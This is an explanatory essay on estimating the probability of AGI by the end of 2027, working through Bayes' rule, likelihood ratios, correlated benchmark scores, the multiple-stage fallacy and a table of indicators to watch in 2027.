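Someone who was surprised by how well AI did on FrontierMath should probably expect AGI sooner than before, but how much sooner depends on why they expected it late. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about how much a high benchmark score tells us about real ability, so Erdil might have little reason to change his forecast even if AI passed every benchmark when Lifland expected it to.

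In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave median forecasts that the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours in 2030 and that AGI would arrive 20 years later, in 2050. If the horizon instead reached 8 hours in September 2026, the AGI forecast could be revised in very different ways. If the experts were wrong only about the benchmark, the 20-year gap would still apply and AGI would arrive in 2046. But the milestone would also have arrived roughly ten times sooner than they expected, and if they were wrong by the same factor about everything, AGI would take two and a half years instead of 24 and arrive in late 2028.

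The second calculation assumes that everything else AGI requires is improving as fast as performance on software tests. Past errors give this mixed support. People underestimated test scores, mathematics and revenue, and revenue comes from real use. But Hinton and Musk expected AI to match a whole profession or the whole range of human ability too soon, and AGI by 2027 is a prediction of that kind. Two failures are too few to establish a rule, especially since people remember them because they failed. Still, a forecaster who cites FrontierMath as a reason to expect AGI early should also explain why the United States had more radiologists in 2023 than when Hinton told people to stop training them.

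## How to weigh versatility and reliability in a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how far a surprising result should move a forecast. In the example below, a forecaster in December 2026 estimates the probability of AGI by the end of 2027. Her inputs are illustrative, and anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

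### A milestone that someone can judge

A forecaster first needs a milestone that other people can check. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on one for a public bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, from following the plot of an unseen film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. A panel of judges decides the result and can take months to do so.

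Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make the Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human involvement. AI can't complete eight tasks without at least one of these. The Riemann proof might be good enough, but a person directed the work, so the judges would have to decide how much direction is too much. The bet also doesn't specify a success rate for most tasks. One task, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, requires 20 successes out of 20. An AI that succeeded on 95% of proofs would pass only 36% of the time.

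*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for 745 agents on 30 benchmarks and found that scores can depend heavily on how a benchmark combines its checks. One legal benchmark has about 60 checks per task and requires an agent to pass them all. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would complete about 5% of the tasks.

The forecaster chooses this milestone:

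- **Breadth:** ten week-long tasks from each of 30 non-physical occupations, drawn at random after the AI's training has ended. The AI may ask the client questions.
- **Success rate:** professionals would accept at least 90% of the 300 results overall and at least half in every occupation. At most three results contain a serious error, such as a deleted database.
- **Cost:** no more than a professional would charge, including any human time spent on setting up the AI and checking its work.
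- **Date:** the system exists by 31 December 2027, even if only inside a company. The judges may finish later.

Without the minimum for each occupation, an AI could fail every task in three of the 30 occupations and still reach 90%. Using more tasks also makes it less likely that an AI passes by luck. An AI with a true success rate of 87% would reach 90% about half of the time on 20 tasks, but only 7% of the time on 300.

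Exact thresholds don't help if they measure the wrong thing. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* specified how quickly a robot must put away clean dishes, but this forecaster would learn nothing about office work from that test.

### Choosing a starting probability

A forecast can start from a base rate. People have been trying to build AI since about 1956. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without success, which is 1.4% for 2027. But the rule gives a year of 1960s research the same weight as a year in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

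Surveys take more into account. The answers of LEAP's experts in spring 2026 imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. At a constant annual rate, that is about a 3% chance by the end of 2027. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, though his milestone differs from hers.

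She picks 5%. LEAP's definition of AGI is the closest to her milestone, but she thinks the chance per year is higher now than a constant rate implies.

A forecaster should start with a probability that predates the evidence she is about to add. METR's assessment of Anthropic had already shaped the AI Futures Project's November forecast, so if she started there, she would count that assessment twice. LEAP's survey closed on 11 May 2026, so she can start from it and add what has happened since.

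### How far one observation should move the estimate

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. To update, she multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier an observation is if AGI is near than if it isn't:

$$\frac{P(\text{near}\mid E)}{P(\text{not near}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{not near})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{near})}{P(E\mid \text{not near})}$$

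Here *E* is the observation, and "near" means that AI reaches her milestone by the end of 2027. She compares two possible developments in the next six months, a new record on a coding benchmark and equal success on unfamiliar work that no program can score, such as planning a research project in a field without a public benchmark.

| | Coding record | Equal success on unfamiliar, hard-to-check work |
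|---|---|---|
| Chance if AGI is near | 98% | 40% |
| Chance if it isn't | 90% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.09 | 8 |
| Estimate if it happens | 5.4% | 30% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 1.0% | 3.2% |

The coding record barely moves her estimate because she expects one whether or not AGI is near. Six months without any record would matter much more, because that would be very surprising if AGI were a year away. A record can still be informative if it far exceeds the trend, but she then has to consider the size of the jump as well as whether someone set a record.

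The two possible estimates in each column average 5% when weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate whatever happens has made a mistake.

She also has to allow for evidence that might be wrong. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Anthropic's pace of development has doubled if AGI is near, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If she knew the pace had doubled, the ratio would be 6. But suppose METR reports a doubling 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. The chance that METR reports a doubling is then 56% if AGI is near (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 26% if it isn't, so the ratio falls to 2.2.

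A 20% chance of a false alarm seems reasonable even for 11 weeks of work by a careful team, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. If Anthropic published the redacted evidence and it cut the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the ratio would rise to 4.

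Forecasters can also work backwards from a change in their forecast to how strong the evidence must be to justify it. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) went from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post that thezvi quotes. If that meant going from a 15% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 to 55%, he treated the new evidence as about seven times as likely in a world where SAR arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. He could then ask whether a heavily redacted report and whatever else he had learned were that strong.

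Someone who had read the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, should have changed their forecast less. thezvi points out that, six weeks earlier, the card already contained an estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### Benchmarks that rise together

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each ratio takes into account the evidence already counted. This is easy to get wrong with benchmarks, because a model that does well on one usually does well on others.

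*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the share at 90% for 19 models on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, compared with the 40–60% that researchers typically find for general intelligence in people. In cybersecurity, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found a share of 95% for ten models on 23 tasks.

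There is a rough way to correct for this. If all the benchmarks are equally correlated and one factor explains a share *s* of the variation, they are worth about 1/*s* independent benchmarks between them, however many there are. At 75%, ten benchmarks are worth about one and a third. Suppose an AI sets a record on all ten, and each record alone would have a likelihood ratio of 2:

| How she counts the ten records | Combined ratio | 5% becomes |
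|---|---|---|
| As ten independent observations | 1,024 | 98% |
| As 1.33 independent observations | 2.5 | 12% |
| As one observation | 2 | 10% |

Almost all the apparent certainty comes from counting the same improvement repeatedly. The correction is crude, partly because the correlations come from comparing weak models with strong ones and may differ among the best models. But no plausible refinement would bring the estimate back to 98%.

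Trends can also share a cause. Epoch AI found that the acceleration on three of its four measures came from reasoning models. Todd notes that METR's time horizons closely track Anthropic's capability index, and suggests that both may depend heavily on agents' coding skills. A rise in one therefore only weakly confirms a rise in the other.

Optimists can fairly reply that a strong common factor is some evidence of versatility, since we would expect one if models were becoming generally more capable. But a factor shared by tests with answer keys may not extend to work without them. When Krsteski and colleagues compared a wider range of tasks, agents were improving fastest at programming and still did worst on business workflows. A good result in office work is therefore more useful to the forecaster than another one in programming.

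She now updates on the main evidence since May. Each row's probabilities assume that she already knows the rows above it.

| Evidence | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records in coding, mathematics and puzzle games, counted together | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 56% | 26% | 2.2 | 15% |
| AI completes 41% of a set of real freelance projects | 50% | 25% | 2 | 25% |
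| OpenAI's and Google's agents reach 80% success only on very short real tasks | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 15% |

The result depends on the starting probability as well as the evidence. With the same ratios, a forecaster who starts at 3% ends at 9%, and one who starts at 10% ends at 26%.

### Splitting the forecast into steps

Another way to estimate the same probability is to split it into steps. The blogger niplav quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who explain that this replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones. A company can forecast sales by multiplying the size of the market by its share of it, or by adding up sales in different regions. An AGI forecast needs both operations, because the main route has several steps and there are other routes around it:

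$$P = r\,v\,\ell+(1-r)\,b$$

The forecaster has to estimate four probabilities, all for the end of 2027:

- *r* is the chance that AI can take over AI research.
- *v* is the chance that some AI is versatile enough for her milestone, given that AI can take over AI research.
- *ℓ* is the chance that this AI is also reliable enough, given both of those.
- *b* is the chance of reaching the milestone if AI can't take over AI research. Human researchers might solve continual learning themselves, for instance, or better memory software might turn out to be enough.

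The deadline lowers *v*. If AI takes over research in November 2027, it has a few weeks to produce something that can do the work of 30 occupations. If AI is equally likely to take over research in any month of 2027, and versatility takes another nine months, it meets the deadline only if it takes over in the first quarter.

The table shows two illustrative sets of inputs, one optimistic and one sceptical. Both already allow for deliberate slowdowns. The last two columns show the effect of changing one input and keeping the rest.

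| Input | Optimist | Sceptic | Optimist's result with the sceptic's value | Sceptic's result with the optimist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research (*r*) | 65% | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Versatility, given that (*v*) | 75% | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Reliability, given both (*ℓ*) | 80% | 40% | 21% | 3% |
| Another route (*b*) | 5% | 1% | 39% | 6% |
| **AGI by the end of 2027** | **41%** | **2%** | | |

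The largest part of the disagreement is about whether AI will take over AI research in time. Changing that input alone cuts the optimist's estimate by almost three-quarters and makes the sceptic's four times as high. If both were certain that AI would take over AI research, the optimist would still put the chance of AGI at 60% and the sceptic at 12%, so their disagreement about versatility and reliability also matters a lot.

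The forecaster can also use the steps to check the odds. With 45% for *r* (in line with Mowshowitz's forecast), 50% for *v*, 60% for *ℓ* and 3% for *b*, the formula gives 15%, the same as her estimate from the odds. If she thinks versatility is much less likely than 50%, she has to change either her estimate or one of the ratios behind it.

### Two opposite mistakes

When people multiply the probabilities of several stages, they often forget that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. *The multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who listed six stages Donald Trump would need to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies a 1.6% chance overall. After Trump had passed four of the stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who has passed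 four stages is probably stronger than Silver thought at the start.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so an argument with enough steps can make anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%.

This happens in arguments about AGI too. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplied the probabilities of a series of conditions and arrived at 0.4%. The authors knew about the problem and said they had allowed for it. For example, their 46% for chip production assumed success at other steps and would otherwise have been much lower. A commenter still found the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive" because it required AI to learn as quickly as a person, and he thought AI would probably transform the world well before it could do that.

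A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that current methods produce broad ability. If they do, automated research, versatility and reliability each have an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If they don't, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each has a 31% chance, and multiplying the three as if they were independent gives 3%. The correct answer is

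$$0.3\times0.8^3+0.7\times0.1^3\approx 15\%$$

which is five times as high. Once AI has taken over AI research, broad ability looks much more likely, so the chance of versatility rises from 31% to 64%.

Adding up the probabilities of alternative routes can cause the reverse error, an overestimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. If a forecaster lists five routes to AGI and gives each 10%, the sum is 50%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 41%. If all five need the same missing breakthrough, that chance may be little more than 10%.

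The steps are related, but one trend doesn't settle all of them. The growth in METR's time horizon should have some influence on both *v* and *ℓ*, since a model that can stay on course through a month of programming has probably also become better at other long tasks. But time horizons in software are weak evidence of whether an AI can learn an unfamiliar job, or how often it makes a serious mistake in one. Someone who concludes that AGI is nearly certain because the time horizon is approaching a work-month has implicitly set *v* and *ℓ* close to 100%.

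### What to watch in 2027

The passage of time is also evidence. Suppose the forecaster's 15% is spread over 2027, with three-quarters of it in the second half. If AI hasn't reached the milestone by 1 July and she has learned nothing else, her estimate should fall to about 12%.

She should write down a likelihood ratio for each indicator below before the results arrive, because it is easy to decide afterwards that she expected them. The thresholds are judgements, but trends can help her set them. If the odds of success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks keep growing as they did from March to October 2026, the success rate will be about 74% in June 2027. The 80% horizon on real work would grow from 16 minutes to 2.7 hours by October if it doubled every 3.6 months, but only to 52 minutes if it doubled every seven. She shouldn't count the two indicators as independent, because both come from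 the same company's agents.

| Observation in 2027 | Latest result | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks, by June | 46% | At least 80% | Under 60% |
| Length of real research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, by October | About 16 minutes | Over 3 hours | Under 1 hour |
| Anthropic's pace of improvement compared with before October 2025, sustained for six months | About 2 times | Over 3 times | Under 1.4 times |
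| AI-written papers on ten unpublished research questions that the original researchers would accept | 0 of 2 | At least 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Scores on ARC Prize's next benchmark for models trained before its release | None yet | At least 50% | Under 10% |
| Fall in an agent's errors on the last 50 of 200 workplace tasks when it can use notes from earlier ones | None yet | At least half | Under a tenth |
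| Spreadsheet and report questions that an AI answers correctly five times out of five, by December | 62.5% | At least 90% | Under 75% |
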